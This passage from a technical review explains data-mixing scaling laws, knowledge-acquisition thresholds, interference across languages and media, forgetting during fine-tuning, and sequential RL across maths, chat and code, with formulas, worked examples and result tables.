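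They tested the theory on 64 models with one billion weights each, trained on different mixtures of 17 domains. On mixtures left out of the fit, their formula had an average error of 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for the additive law and 7.0% for the exponential law. It used five coefficients per domain, compared with 35 for the additive law and 19 for the exponential law. In another test, they fitted the formula to models with 122 million weights and used it to choose a mixture for a one-billion-weight model. The resulting loss matched that of a mixture chosen with the additive law, which Shukor and colleagues had fitted to runs that included the larger scale.

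The theory treats the specialised skills of different domains as separate, so it cannot directly represent how training on code makes a model better at advanced maths. In simulations, its predictions stayed accurate when up to 40% of these skills overlapped. Dai and Zheng suggest that modelling the overlap could still improve predictions for closely related domains, which would include the code and maths pair that Hamidieh and colleagues found.

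### Thresholds that a smooth curve can miss

In Dai and Zheng's theory, each domain contains skills of every frequency, so slightly increasing a domain's share of the mixture makes a few more skills worth learning, and the loss changes gradually. The change can be abrupt when all the items in a dataset are equally common. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. The researchers mixed the biographies with web text and tested whether models could complete sentences about these people.

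A model with 70 million weights learned almost nothing from biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of its training data, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million weights, trained on a larger set of biographies, stayed near zero accuracy up to a 30% share and reached 80% accuracy at a 40% share. Longer training hardly helped. At a 20% share, the smaller model still could not recall the biographies after training on each one about 3,000 times.

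Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a bag of limited size, who takes the most valuable items first. Suppose that storing a biography reduces the total loss by 3 units when biographies make up 10% of training, and by 12 units when they make up 40%. If using the same space for a pattern from web text would reduce the loss by 8 units, the model will store no biographies at 10%, but at 40% they will start to displace web patterns. A larger model has already stored the most useful web patterns, so the next one may reduce the loss by only 2 units. In that case, the model will store biographies even at 10%.

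The theory also predicts that the threshold, the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact, is proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as capacity grows. Gu and colleagues estimated α + 1 at 1.28 from the web loss and measured 1.15 in their experiments. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. Tests of existing models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families showed a similar trend. Larger models generally answered questions about less popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page visits.

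A smooth formula fitted to small models can miss such a threshold because all the trial runs may fall on one side of it. If only the 70-million-weight model were tested, at shares of 10% to 25%, the biographies would seem to have no effect. The fitted curve would then predict no benefit at higher shares or in larger models, even though models would learn the biographies in those cases. Gu and colleagues found a related failure when they fitted curves to the training time needed at shares of 30% and above. At 25%, the model needed more than twice as long as an exponential curve predicted and almost three times as long as a power law did.

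The threshold can make it useful to throw data away. Gu and colleagues kept only 56% of a set of biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often, and accuracy rose from near zero to 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was still near zero.

This is consistent with the smooth curves that Ye and colleagues found. Code and books contain varied material, and many thresholds at different frequencies can average out to a smooth curve. Gu and colleagues expect abrupt changes to be less visible in varied datasets, but say that a particular fact or procedure can still have a threshold. They found one for calculating the slope of a line, a simple reasoning task. Thresholds are most likely to matter when a source makes up a small share of the mixture, as knowledge-rich sources usually do. Wikipedia, for example, supplied less than 0.1% of the training tokens for OLMo 2, a family of open models.

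The same reasoning could apply to harmful knowledge. If a dangerous procedure is rare in the training data, a small trial model might fail to learn it while the full-size model succeeds, so a safety test of the small model would be falsely reassuring. Gu and colleagues did not test harmful material, but their results are a good reason to be cautious about safety tests of small models.

### Predicted loss and actual behaviour

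All these methods predict loss or benchmark results, but many safety questions are about what a model will do. Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) described this gap before any of the mixing laws above appeared. A large model's loss on a broad range of text is predictable, but its specific abilities and outputs are hard to predict. The paper argues that predictable progress encourages rapid development, while this unpredictability makes it hard to anticipate the consequences of releasing a model.

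Since then, researchers have become better at predicting some specific abilities. Gu and colleagues can estimate how common a fact must be before a model of a given size learns it, and Hamidieh and colleagues can predict much of the variation in programming results from the training mixture. Both groups knew which ability they wanted to measure, but a developer can't fit a curve to a behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

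Loss is also too coarse to reveal many changes in behaviour. Suppose a new mixture makes a model much more likely to produce a kind of harmful text that makes up one in every 10,000 tokens of the test data. If the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.0004. The smallest average error that Ye and colleagues reported for the exponential law on new mixtures was 0.0074, about 18 times as large. An error of that size would hide the harmful change, which would also count as a slight improvement because it lowers the average loss.

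Developers could measure a behaviour directly, such as the proportion of dangerous requests a model refuses, and fit a mixing law to that instead. They would need small models that already show the behaviour, which is a problem if the behaviour appears only above a certain size. They would also have to account for the effects of later training. Chen and colleagues suggest that a pretraining mixture dominated by narrow or biased sources may make later safety training harder. Developers could test this by pretraining models on different mixtures, giving them all the same safety training and comparing how often they refuse dangerous requests.

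## Many languages and media in one model

Dai and Zheng's theory predicts that domains interfere less in a larger model. Languages, speech and images are a demanding test of this prediction because some pairs share almost no words or symbols.

The prediction assumes that domains compete for capacity, so that learning more French leaves a small network less room for Chinese. But a network can also use the same weights for whatever two domains share, such as facts that hold in any language. Adding a domain therefore takes capacity from the others but may also help the network learn them. A larger network should have less competition for capacity and still benefit from what the domains share.

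### When speech and text start to help each other

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) put this harm and benefit into a formula. They ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, code, speech, images and molecules, with models of 8 million to 30 billion weights. As in Gato, they turned all the data into tokens, with 1,024 for each image and about 50 for each second of speech.

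For one kind of data on its own, they fitted the loss as

L(N, D_j) = E_j + A_j/N^α_j + B_j/D_j^β_j

where N is the number of weights, D_j is the number of training tokens and E_j is the level towards which the loss falls. When two kinds of data share a network and each supplies half of the tokens, the formula becomes

L(N, D_i, D_j) = ½[L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)] − C_ij + A_ij/N^α_ij + B_ij/D^β_ij

where D is the total number of tokens. The term in square brackets, once halved, is the average loss of two separate networks with N weights each. C_ij is the synergy, the most that joint training can lower the loss because the two kinds of data share information. The last two terms represent competition, which shrinks as the network or the dataset grows. Joint training overtakes separate training when C_ij is larger than the two competition terms together. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point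 where they are equal the competition barrier.

In an invented example, the synergy is 0.3 and the competition is 0.6/√N + 0.6/√D, with N and D in billions:

| Weights | Tokens | Competition | Joint loss compared with separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 billion | 0.72 | 0.42 higher |
| 4 billion | 25 billion | 0.42 | 0.12 higher |
| 4 billion | 2,500 billion | 0.31 | 0.01 higher |
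| 16 billion | 25 billion | 0.27 | 0.03 lower |

With four billion weights, no amount of data is enough to reach the barrier, because the first competition term alone equals the synergy. Above that size, more data can compensate for a smaller network, so many combinations of size and data lie on the barrier.

Aghajanyan and colleagues calculated which of these combinations needs the least computation. For speech and text, it was 28.35 billion weights and 45.12 billion tokens. They had fitted the formula to networks with at most 6.7 billion weights, so this was a prediction for a network more than four times as large. To test it, they trained networks with 30 billion weights on about 50 billion tokens of speech, text or both. The joint network crossed the barrier, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) lower than the average perplexity of the two separate networks.

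Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted this result in advance, which makes it better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But the next-largest network in the test had 2.7 billion weights, so the true crossover could lie well below 28 billion. They also fitted the formula to six other pairs, such as code with molecules, but didn't test those predictions at a larger size. The formula averages the two losses, so a model could get worse on one kind of data while the average improves.

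The two kinds of data also competed during training. In one run with 2.7 billion weights, the perplexity on speech stopped improving for about 15,000 steps, although the average over speech and text usually fell smoothly. Such pauses were rarer in larger networks. However, sudden jumps in the size of the gradient, a sign of unstable training, were more common in larger networks, especially for pairs of data types that competed strongly.

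### The curse of multilinguality

Adding languages to a model can raise its loss on each of them, an effect researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured it in *ATLAS*, a study of 774 training runs. Their models had 10 million to 8 billion weights, and the training text covered more than 400 languages, 48 of which they used for evaluation.

For the curse itself, they trained models on sets of four to 50 languages, with an equal share for each, and fitted the formula

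L = L_∞ + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D^β

where K is the number of languages and D is the number of tokens in the language under test. The exponent φ came out at 0.11 and ψ at −0.04. With four times as many languages, the part of the loss due to limited capacity therefore rises by 16% (4^0.11 = 1.16). The part due to limited data falls by 5%, provided each language keeps the same amount of text, because languages learn from one another.

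A developer can add languages without raising the loss by keeping both of its parts constant. Multiplying the number of languages by r then requires multiplying the model's size by r^(φ/α) and the data per language by r^(ψ/β). Longpre and colleagues calculate that a model with four times as many languages needs 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, which is 32% fewer tokens per language.

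Training computation rises about 3.8 times. Four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would take four times the computation of one, so the joint model saves little in training. It mainly saves on size, since the four models together would have almost three times as many weights as the joint model. The calculation assumes equal shares and ignores repeated text, which is a serious omission for languages with little text.

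Multilingual training reduced efficiency most for English, which gains less from other languages than they gain from it.

To compare individual pairs, Longpre and colleagues trained a model with two billion weights on 42 billion tokens of one language and recorded its loss. They then trained a bilingual model, with half its text in each language, until it reached the same loss. The transfer score is

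score = 2 − (tokens for the bilingual model)/(tokens for the single-language model)

If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them are in the language being tested and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the second language has helped and the score is +0.5. At 105 billion, the score is −0.5.

The published matrix covers 38 × 38 = 1,444 combinations, but only 80 to 90 of the scores come from bilingual training. Longpre and colleagues estimated the rest from how fine-tuning on one language changed the loss on others. In checks against measured scores, these estimates had an R² of 0.85.

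Most related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Swedish and Norwegian, did better when trained together. But the average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, so interference was common at this size. Except among close relatives, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much it was helped in return (r = −0.11).

Longpre and colleagues then tested some of the pairs again at different model sizes. Languages that interfered with each other in small models had scores closer to zero in larger ones, and the benefit between languages that helped each other grew modestly. Longer training left the gap between helpful and interfering pairs largely unchanged. This is more direct evidence about scale than the results from Gato or most of the robot models, because the languages and the method stayed the same while the size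 changed.

### Text and images from the start

Several robot models that were first trained on language lost some of their language abilities when they were then trained on robot data. Developers can avoid such an abrupt change in training data by mixing text and images throughout pretraining.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, gave models 250 billion tokens of text and added up to 75 billion tokens from documents with images. At each model size, the average score on 16 text benchmarks stayed about the same. They also estimated how much computation a mixed model needs to match the loss of a text-only model on text:

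| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Computation on text | Total computation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 104.7% |
| 20 | 91.5% | 109.8% |
| 30 | 89.9% | 116.9% |

The additional documents reduced the computation needed on text by up to 10%, but processing them took more computation than that saved. A developer who cares only about text would do better without them, while one who also wants a model that understands images gives up a little text performance. These figures come from fitted curves, and achieving them may require a different balance of model size and data, so the same result may not hold for a fixed model size. Wu and colleagues also found that mixed training improved spatial reasoning in tests that used only text.

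Documents with images also contain text, so the benefit may not come from the pictures. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares models trained with pictures to matched models trained with the visual content removed. Text loss changed with model size in nearly the same way in both groups. Average scores on 15 text benchmarks were also close at every size, although the models trained with pictures did better in coding, general understanding and commonsense reasoning. The small models showed little interference, so larger models could not reduce it by much.

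Captions may harm a model's handling of text more than pictures do. For *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other media. Adding video without captions slightly improved perplexity on ordinary web text, while adding captioned images gave the worst perplexity of the mixtures. Tong and colleagues suspect that captions pull the model away from ordinary prose, and text results were worse when the captions differed more from such prose. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone.

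Their network had separate layers for text and images in each block, which improved both abilities compared with fully shared layers. The low interference therefore comes partly from sharing fewer weights.

The timing of the images also matters. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) compared three training schedules with the same totals of text and visual tokens. One used 10% visual tokens throughout, and the other two introduced visual tokens at higher concentrations, either halfway or 80% of the way through training. The early schedule beat the latest one on all six measures, including text knowledge (45.5 against 43.1) and visual reasoning (43.8 against 39.0). When images were added late, text performance dropped before recovering.

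Kimi K2.5 itself is a less clear example, because the Kimi Team built it from a model already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. After joint pretraining, the team fine-tuned it on text alone, with examples that handled images through program code. This was enough for the model to begin using tools on real images, though it sometimes ignored the images. Fine-tuning on both text and images worked much worse, possibly because good visual examples were scarce.

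The team then used RL on visual tasks such as counting objects and reading charts. Scores on three text benchmarks rose:

| Text benchmark | Before visual RL | After visual RL |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, questions across many subjects | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| LongBench v2, questions on long documents | 56.7% | 58.9% |

The Kimi Team attributes the gains to less uncertainty on questions that resemble visual tasks, such as those involving counting. But it reports no run with the same amount of RL on text, so general practice at reasoning could explain some or all of the improvement. The comparison also used a single model, so it doesn't show whether this transfer grows with model size.

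### Do larger models forget less?

Retaining earlier domains is harder in fine-tuning than in joint training, because the fine-tuning data usually omits them. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger models kept more. Making pretraining data 1% of the fine-tuning mixture helped limit the forgetting.

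Earlier experiments gave similar results. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which pretrained models forgot less as they grew, possibly because larger networks' representations of different things overlap less (are closer to orthogonal), so changing one disturbs the others less. But *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites findings that size helped only pretrained models, and that longer training could remove the benefit. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites an experiment on language models with one to seven billion weights in which the larger ones forgot more.

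Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers hold constant. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports results for Pythia, a family of open language models. Forgetting, measured as the rise in loss, fell from 3.1 nats (units based on natural logarithms) in the model with 160 million weights to 0.10 nats in the one with 12 billion. A rise of 3.1 nats cuts the probability the model gives the correct token to about a 22nd of its former value, while a rise of 0.10 cuts it by about 10%. The paper attributes the difference to the amount of fine-tuning data per weight. For example, 40 million tokens is one token for every four weights in the smallest of these models, but one for every 300 in the largest. With more fine-tuning data, large models forgot too, and the paper calls their forgetting "deferred rather than absent".

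*RL's Razor* (2025) compares models by what they gain from fine-tuning. Larger models started with better general abilities, but models of every size lost substantial ability elsewhere when they were trained to high accuracy on science questions by imitating example answers. A large model may therefore forget less than a small one after the same amount of fine-tuning, but just as much for the same improvement. The second comparison matters more to a developer who trains until the new skill is good enough.

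*CapTrack* (2026) covers more kinds of forgetting, including changes in a model's default behaviour and in how well it follows required formats. It reports no consistent relationship between model size and forgetting for most abilities, although smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources. The training objective, the data and the ability being tested mattered more than size.

The evidence that competition shrinks with scale is therefore stronger for skills learned together than for skills learned one after another. Neither kind of experiment shows whether unwanted behaviours spread less in larger models. A large model might even keep a bad habit that a small one would lose, if it has enough capacity to learn new skills without overwriting the habit.

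## Reinforcement learning on maths, code, chat and writing

Hu and colleagues trained a robot model by RL on one task after another, and it forgot almost nothing. Four studies from 2026 found that language models can forget much more when trained by RL on one subject after another.

All four used versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the scores of several answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

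### Losing and regaining maths

*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* used RL to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, on code, maths, question answering and creative writing in turn, with 5,120 examples of each. Programs checked the answers and ran the code, while a larger model compared each piece of writing with a reference text.

| Latest training stage | Maths | Code | Question answering | Writing |
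|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.19 | 29.57 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
| Code | 59.63 | 52.67 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| Maths | 66.49 | 50.69 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
| Question answering | 59.90 | 50.99 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| Creative writing | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 |
| Maths refresh | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 |

The question-answering stage lowered the maths score by 6.59 points, almost everything the maths stage had added. But when the researchers trained the original model on question answering alone, its maths score rose from 43.19 to 55.31. Code training also raised the maths score, by more than 16 points. Perhaps training on any of these subjects gives the model practice in long reasoning, and a model that has already had this practice gains little from more of it and can only lose what is specific to maths.

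Training on creative writing lowered the maths score by another 2.24 points. In a separate run, training on creative writing straight after maths did not lower the maths score, which was 66.84 before and 67.16 after. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

A final round of maths training recovered most of the lost maths score and hardly changed the other scores. The researchers call this refresh short, but its best checkpoint came after 135 steps, compared with 180 for the original maths stage, though most of the improvement came early. A refresh of similar length on all four domains brought maths back only to 63.54 but left the other three scores slightly higher.

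Phi-4-mini, a model from another family, showed the same pattern much more weakly. Training on question answering lowered its maths score from 48.14 to 47.56, and 45 steps of maths training raised it to 48.76. A drop of 0.58 points in one run is weak evidence of interference.

### Why the gradients looked harmless

If training on question answering damages maths, one might expect the gradients of the two domains to point in opposite directions. Researchers check this with the cosine of the angle between them:

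cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ × ‖g₂‖)

The dot product g₁ · g₂ multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. At 0 they are orthogonal (at right angles), so a tiny step for one domain leaves the other's loss unchanged.

The cosine between maths and question answering stayed close to zero throughout training. However, the researchers measured it in a separate run that mixed all four domains, not in the sequence in which the model lost maths ability. We would also expect two unrelated directions among four billion weights to have a cosine near zero, typically about 0.00002 for a random pair.

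Two gradients can also conflict on individual weights when their dot product is zero. Suppose a network has two weights, with a maths gradient of (1, 2) and a question-answering gradient of (2, −1). The dot product is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, but the gradients have the same sign for the first weight and opposite signs for the second. The researchers compared gradients module by module, where a module is one block of weights within a layer, such as an attention block, which moves information between tokens, or an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Some modules showed consistent conflict and others consistent agreement, but the cosines were small even in these modules.

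A gradient also describes only a very small step from one point. The question-answering stage took 300 steps, and the maths gradient could change along the way. A cosine near zero therefore shows no strong overall conflict at that moment, but it cannot predict the effect of a whole training stage.

The researchers used RL to train a specialist on each domain and found that 77% to 89% of each specialist's weights had moved by less than both 0.0000001 and a thousandth of their original value.

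They then compared neurons, the individual units in the MLP blocks. For each specialist, they selected the 10% of neurons in each layer that had changed most. For every pair of specialists, less than 19% of the neurons selected for at least one were selected for both, compared with about 5% if the selection were random. This means that less than a third of one specialist's selected neurons were also selected for the other.

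When the comparison was repeated with the neurons most active on each domain, maths and question answering had an overlap score of 0.515, which means that about two-thirds of these neurons were the same. Training on question answering can therefore damage maths by changing neurons that maths relies on, even if maths training had barely changed them. Creative writing overlapped much less with the other domains, with scores of 0.263 to 0.296.

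The direction of the weight changes may also matter. In the neurons that both specialists had changed heavily, code and maths training mostly moved the weights in similar directions. Maths and question-answering training moved them in opposing directions in layers 3 to 6 and in similar directions in layers 14 to 21. This fits the finding that code training helped maths, while training on question answering after maths harmed it. But training on question answering before maths helped maths, so direction cannot fully explain these effects.

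### Small changes in sensitive directions

A small change in the weights can do a lot of damage if the loss rises steeply in that direction. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* expresses this by splitting the increase in the maths loss into two terms:

ΔL = g · δ + ½ δᵀH̄δ

Here δ is the change in the weights during later training, and g is the gradient of the maths loss just before that training starts. H̄ is a weighted average of the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The first-order term, g · δ, is how much the maths loss would change if the gradient stayed at g, and the curvature term is the rest of the change.

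A network with two weights, x and y, and the loss L = ½(100x² + y²) has its minimum at x = y = 0. The gradient there is zero, so the first-order term is zero for any step. But a step of (0.1, 1.0) raises the loss from 0 to ½(1 + 1) = 1.0. Half of this increase comes from x, although x accounts for only 1% of the squared distance moved (0.01 out of 1.01).

The same example shows how a refresh could work quickly. At the new point, the gradient is (10, 1). One step with a learning rate of 0.01 returns x to 0 but lowers y only to 0.99. The loss falls from 1.0 to 0.49, so the step removes about half the damage and keeps almost all the later change to y.

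If damage is concentrated in this way, undoing a small part of the later training should restore some of the maths ability. The researchers tested this by resetting selected neurons to their values from before the question-answering stage, with no further training. They favoured neurons that were active in both domains, had changed a lot and had moved against the direction of maths training.

Rolling back 1.3% of the units recovered 20.4% of the lost maths accuracy, or 1.35 points, and lowered question answering by only 0.06 points. Rolling back a random selection of the same size lowered maths accuracy by 0.41 points. Rolling back 9.8% of the units, including attention blocks, recovered 57.4% of the lost maths accuracy and lowered question answering by 0.13 points.

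This is better evidence than the gradient measurements because the researchers intervened and maths improved, but it doesn't establish which property of the neurons matters. All ten selection rules they tried at the 1.3% level recovered some maths performance, and choosing neurons by activity alone did as well as the full rule when the number of neurons per layer stayed the same.

The curvature explanation has less support. The equation holds for any smooth loss, so it cannot show on its own that curvature caused the damage. Showing that would require measuring both terms in the equation, but the paper leaves the average curvature along the path for future work. The researchers measured curvature only at individual checkpoints. After the maths stage, it was 4.5 and 7.4 times as high in the rollback direction as in two random directions. After the question-answering stage, it was negative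 in the rollback direction, meaning the loss curved downwards.

The theory of rapid recovery also assumes that the maths loss is smooth and almost flat at the starting point, and that its average curvature is positive in the directions that the two domains share. Other directions must have limited influence on these, and the refresh must stay within a set distance of the old weights. The theory also assumes ordinary gradient descent on a fixed loss, but the experiments used an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and in RL the loss changes as the model's answers change.

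### Maths before chat, or chat before maths

RL can score maths answers with an automatic check, but chat usually needs a reward model, a network that estimates how good a reply is. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on maths then chat, and in the reverse order, making two passes over each domain's data.

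| Training | Qwen maths | Qwen chat | Llama maths | Llama chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 61.3 | 3.3 | – | – |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Maths, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Chat, then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Equal mixture | 58.9 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 23.4 |

One of the three tests in the chat average is scored from −100 to 100, so the average can be negative, and a one-point difference in chat is not equivalent to a one-point difference in maths.

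Qwen's chat score was 9.6 points lower when it trained on maths before chat than when it trained on chat alone. Cai and colleagues call this rigidity, meaning that earlier training limits what later training can achieve. They report a gap of 1.3 points for maths after chat, although the averages in their results table imply 0.9. Qwen also forgot some of its chat training, with its chat score falling by 6.9 points when maths followed. Even after that drop, the score was higher than when chat came last.

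The proposed explanation for rigidity is low entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69, and if one has 99% and the other has 1%, it is 0.06. Maths training usually lowered entropy, and chat training raised it. RL can reward only what the model writes, so a model that rarely varies its answers has fewer chances to discover better ones. The measurements fit this explanation, but a direct test would keep entropy high during maths training and check whether chat improved more afterwards.

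Based on the Qwen results, Cai and colleagues suggest training first on the domain that keeps entropy high, which here is chat. Llama's results favour the opposite order. Its chat score after maths was slightly above the chat-only score, so it showed no sign of rigidity, and maths training after chat erased its chat gains. The average score over all the tests was higher with chat first for Qwen (42.0 against 39.7) and with maths first for Llama (27.9 against 21.5).

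The order mattered even more with a third stage, instruction following, which trains a model to obey checkable requirements such as avoiding commas. Qwen scored 59.9 in maths after training on chat, maths and instruction following in that order, but only 0.9 when maths came before chat. The low-scoring model still averaged 35.3 on tests of general knowledge and logic, so it may have stopped giving maths answers in a usable form rather than lost the ability. In another trial, maths performance fell sharply during later chat training if the maths stage had rewarded only correctness, but stayed stable if that stage had also required a strict layout for the reasoning and the answer.

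Mixing maths and chat in every batch avoids the question of which to train first, but it didn't remove the interference. Maths scores rose with the share of maths in the mixture, yet even a mixture with 90% maths trailed training on maths alone. The equal mixture is a fairer comparison than Gato's with its Atari specialist, because each domain received the same number of passes in the joint run as in its own. However, the joint runs had a penalty for drifting from the original model, which was at least ten times weaker or absent in maths-only training, so mixing may not explain the whole gap. Joint RL does not always cause such losses. *To Mix or To Merge* compared it with merging separately trained models and found little interference.

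### Gradient surgery

When domains share a batch, their gradients can conflict at the same step. Gradient surgery, a method from 2020, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. If g₁ · g₂ is negative, the method replaces g₁ with

g₁′ = g₁ − [(g₁ · g₂) / ‖g₂‖²] g₂

and changes g₂ in the same way, using the original g₁. The model then takes a step based on the sum of the two new gradients.

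If g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1), their dot product is −0.5 and the squared length of g₂ is 1.25. Surgery adds 0.4 × g₂ to g₁, which gives (0.8, 0.4), at right angles to g₂. It also adds 0.5 × the original g₁ to g₂, which gives (0, 1), at right angles to the original g₁. The combined gradient changes from (0.5, 1) to (0.8, 1.4). For a very small step with the same learning rate, both losses fall faster than they would without surgery, partly because the combined gradient is longer.

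If the dot product over the whole network is zero or positive, ordinary gradient surgery does nothing, even if the gradients conflict in some modules. If it is negative, surgery also alters the gradients in modules where they agree. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the formula to each module separately. The calculation added less than three minutes to a run of about 30 hours.

| Method | Qwen, average of all tests | Llama, average of all tests |
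|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture without surgery | 40.4 | 25.9 |
| Surgery on the whole gradient | 44.2 | 30.1 |
| Surgery on each module | 44.9 | 30.2 |

Surgery helped both models, but applying it to each module added only 0.7 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama. The averages also depend heavily on one chat test, AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges whether a reply is better than GPT-4's. Qwen's score on it rose from 26.2 to 59.3 with per-module surgery, and this rise accounts for about two-thirds of the gain in its overall average. Qwen's maths score rose by 1.1 points, while Llama's fell by 0.6.

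When instruction following was added as a third domain, per-module surgery had a clearer advantage on Llama, averaging 32.6 compared with 30.3 for whole-gradient surgery and 27.3 for plain mixing. On Qwen, it averaged 45.0, only 0.4 points above plain mixing, and whole-gradient surgery scored lower than both.

### Protecting earlier stages

Gradient surgery needs examples from both domains at every step, which a developer who trains on one domain at a time doesn't have. Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *CARE-RL*, use the weight changes from earlier stages instead. They first measured the losses in ordinary sequential training, with Qwen3-4B learning instruction following, then chat, then maths:

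| Latest training stage | Instruction following | Chat | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 37.9 | 53.5 |
| Instruction following | 38.6 | 36.8 | 52.7 |
| Chat | 36.9 | 43.4 | 48.1 |
| Maths | 36.7 | 42.1 | 62.3 |

The two later stages removed about a fifth of the model's gain in instruction following (1.9 of 9.9 points). Almost all of this loss came during chat training. Chat training also lowered the maths score by 4.6 points before the model had received any RL on maths, which shows that interference can reduce abilities from earlier training as well as those learned in a previous RL stage.

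CARE-RL finds the main directions in which each stage moved the weights. In later stages, it multiplies any part of an update that continues in one of these directions by 1.2 and any part that goes against it by 0.2. If the earlier direction was (1, 0), an update of (−0.5, 1) becomes (−0.1, 1), and an update of (0.5, 1) becomes (0.6, 1).

The full method scored 38.1 on instruction following and averaged 50.7 overall, compared with 36.7 and 48.3 for ordinary sequential training. About half of the overall gain came from the method's better reward model for chat. Removing every part of an update along the earlier directions reduced the average loss in earlier domains from 1.5 to 0.4 points, but the overall average reached only 48.7, so strong protection against forgetting can limit new learning.

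These results come from one random seed, and the comparisons between methods need independent confirmation. For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues list some baseline chat scores that are identical to those Cai and colleagues report for partly different tests.

### When one step reverses the last

Gradient surgery compares gradients at the same parameter values, but a model's parameters change with each step. *One Step, One Lead*, from September 2026, examines whether a step on one domain undoes the effect of the previous step. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B one update on maths and then one on chat, and measured how much the chat update raised the loss on other maths problems. They repeated this 32 times with different questions and answers.

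Their measure, which they call backtracking, uses tokens in maths answers that the maths update made less likely and the chat update made more likely again:

B = (1/N) × Σ (−uᵢ) × dᵢ

N is the total number of tokens, uᵢ is the change in token i's log-probability after the maths update, and dᵢ is the change after the chat update. The sum includes only tokens with a negative uᵢ and a positive dᵢ. A token whose log-probability falls by 0.02 and then rises by 0.015 contributes 0.0003 to the sum.

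More backtracking was associated with more damage to maths, with a rank correlation of 0.40 (1 would be perfect agreement). Conflict between the gradients at the starting point failed to identify the harmful updates, with correlations of −0.19 for the whole gradient and −0.22 by module. However, the 95% interval for the backtracking correlation was wide, from 0.05 to 0.69, and the experiment trained only the network's last block and output layer, about 2.5% of the weights.

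Backtracking can also be measured only after both updates. To predict it in advance, the researchers ranked tokens by how far the previous step had lowered their probability. This ranking placed a token that would rebound above one that wouldn't 56.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An estimate based on curvature did so 49.8% of the time. That estimate was an approximation over a small part of the network, so the result doesn't refute the curvature account of forgetting. On a subset of the runs, extending the estimate from 2.5% to 20% of the weights improved its score from 50.8% to 53.4%.

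The researchers turned this weak signal into a training method. Each step gives one domain extra weight and discourages the model from raising tokens in that domain that the previous step lowered. They tested it on a mixture of maths, code, chat and instruction following:

| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B, average | Qwen3-8B-Base, average |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 42.8 | 22.4 |
| Plain joint RL | 43.0 | 35.1 |
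| Joint RL with a penalty for drift | 43.1 | 37.0 |
| Per-module gradient surgery | 45.6 | 32.7 |
| *One Step, One Lead* | 48.2 | 37.4 |

The new method had the highest average on both models, but on the smaller one a simple penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model came within 0.4 points. Per-module surgery beat plain joint RL on the larger model but did worse on the smaller one, where it scored 8.8 on code compared with 21.2 for joint RL. Removing gradient conflicts therefore does not reliably fix interference. Plain joint RL also lowered the larger model's code score from 33.1 to 26.0 even though code made up a quarter of the examples, so including a domain in the mixture does not guarantee improvement in it.

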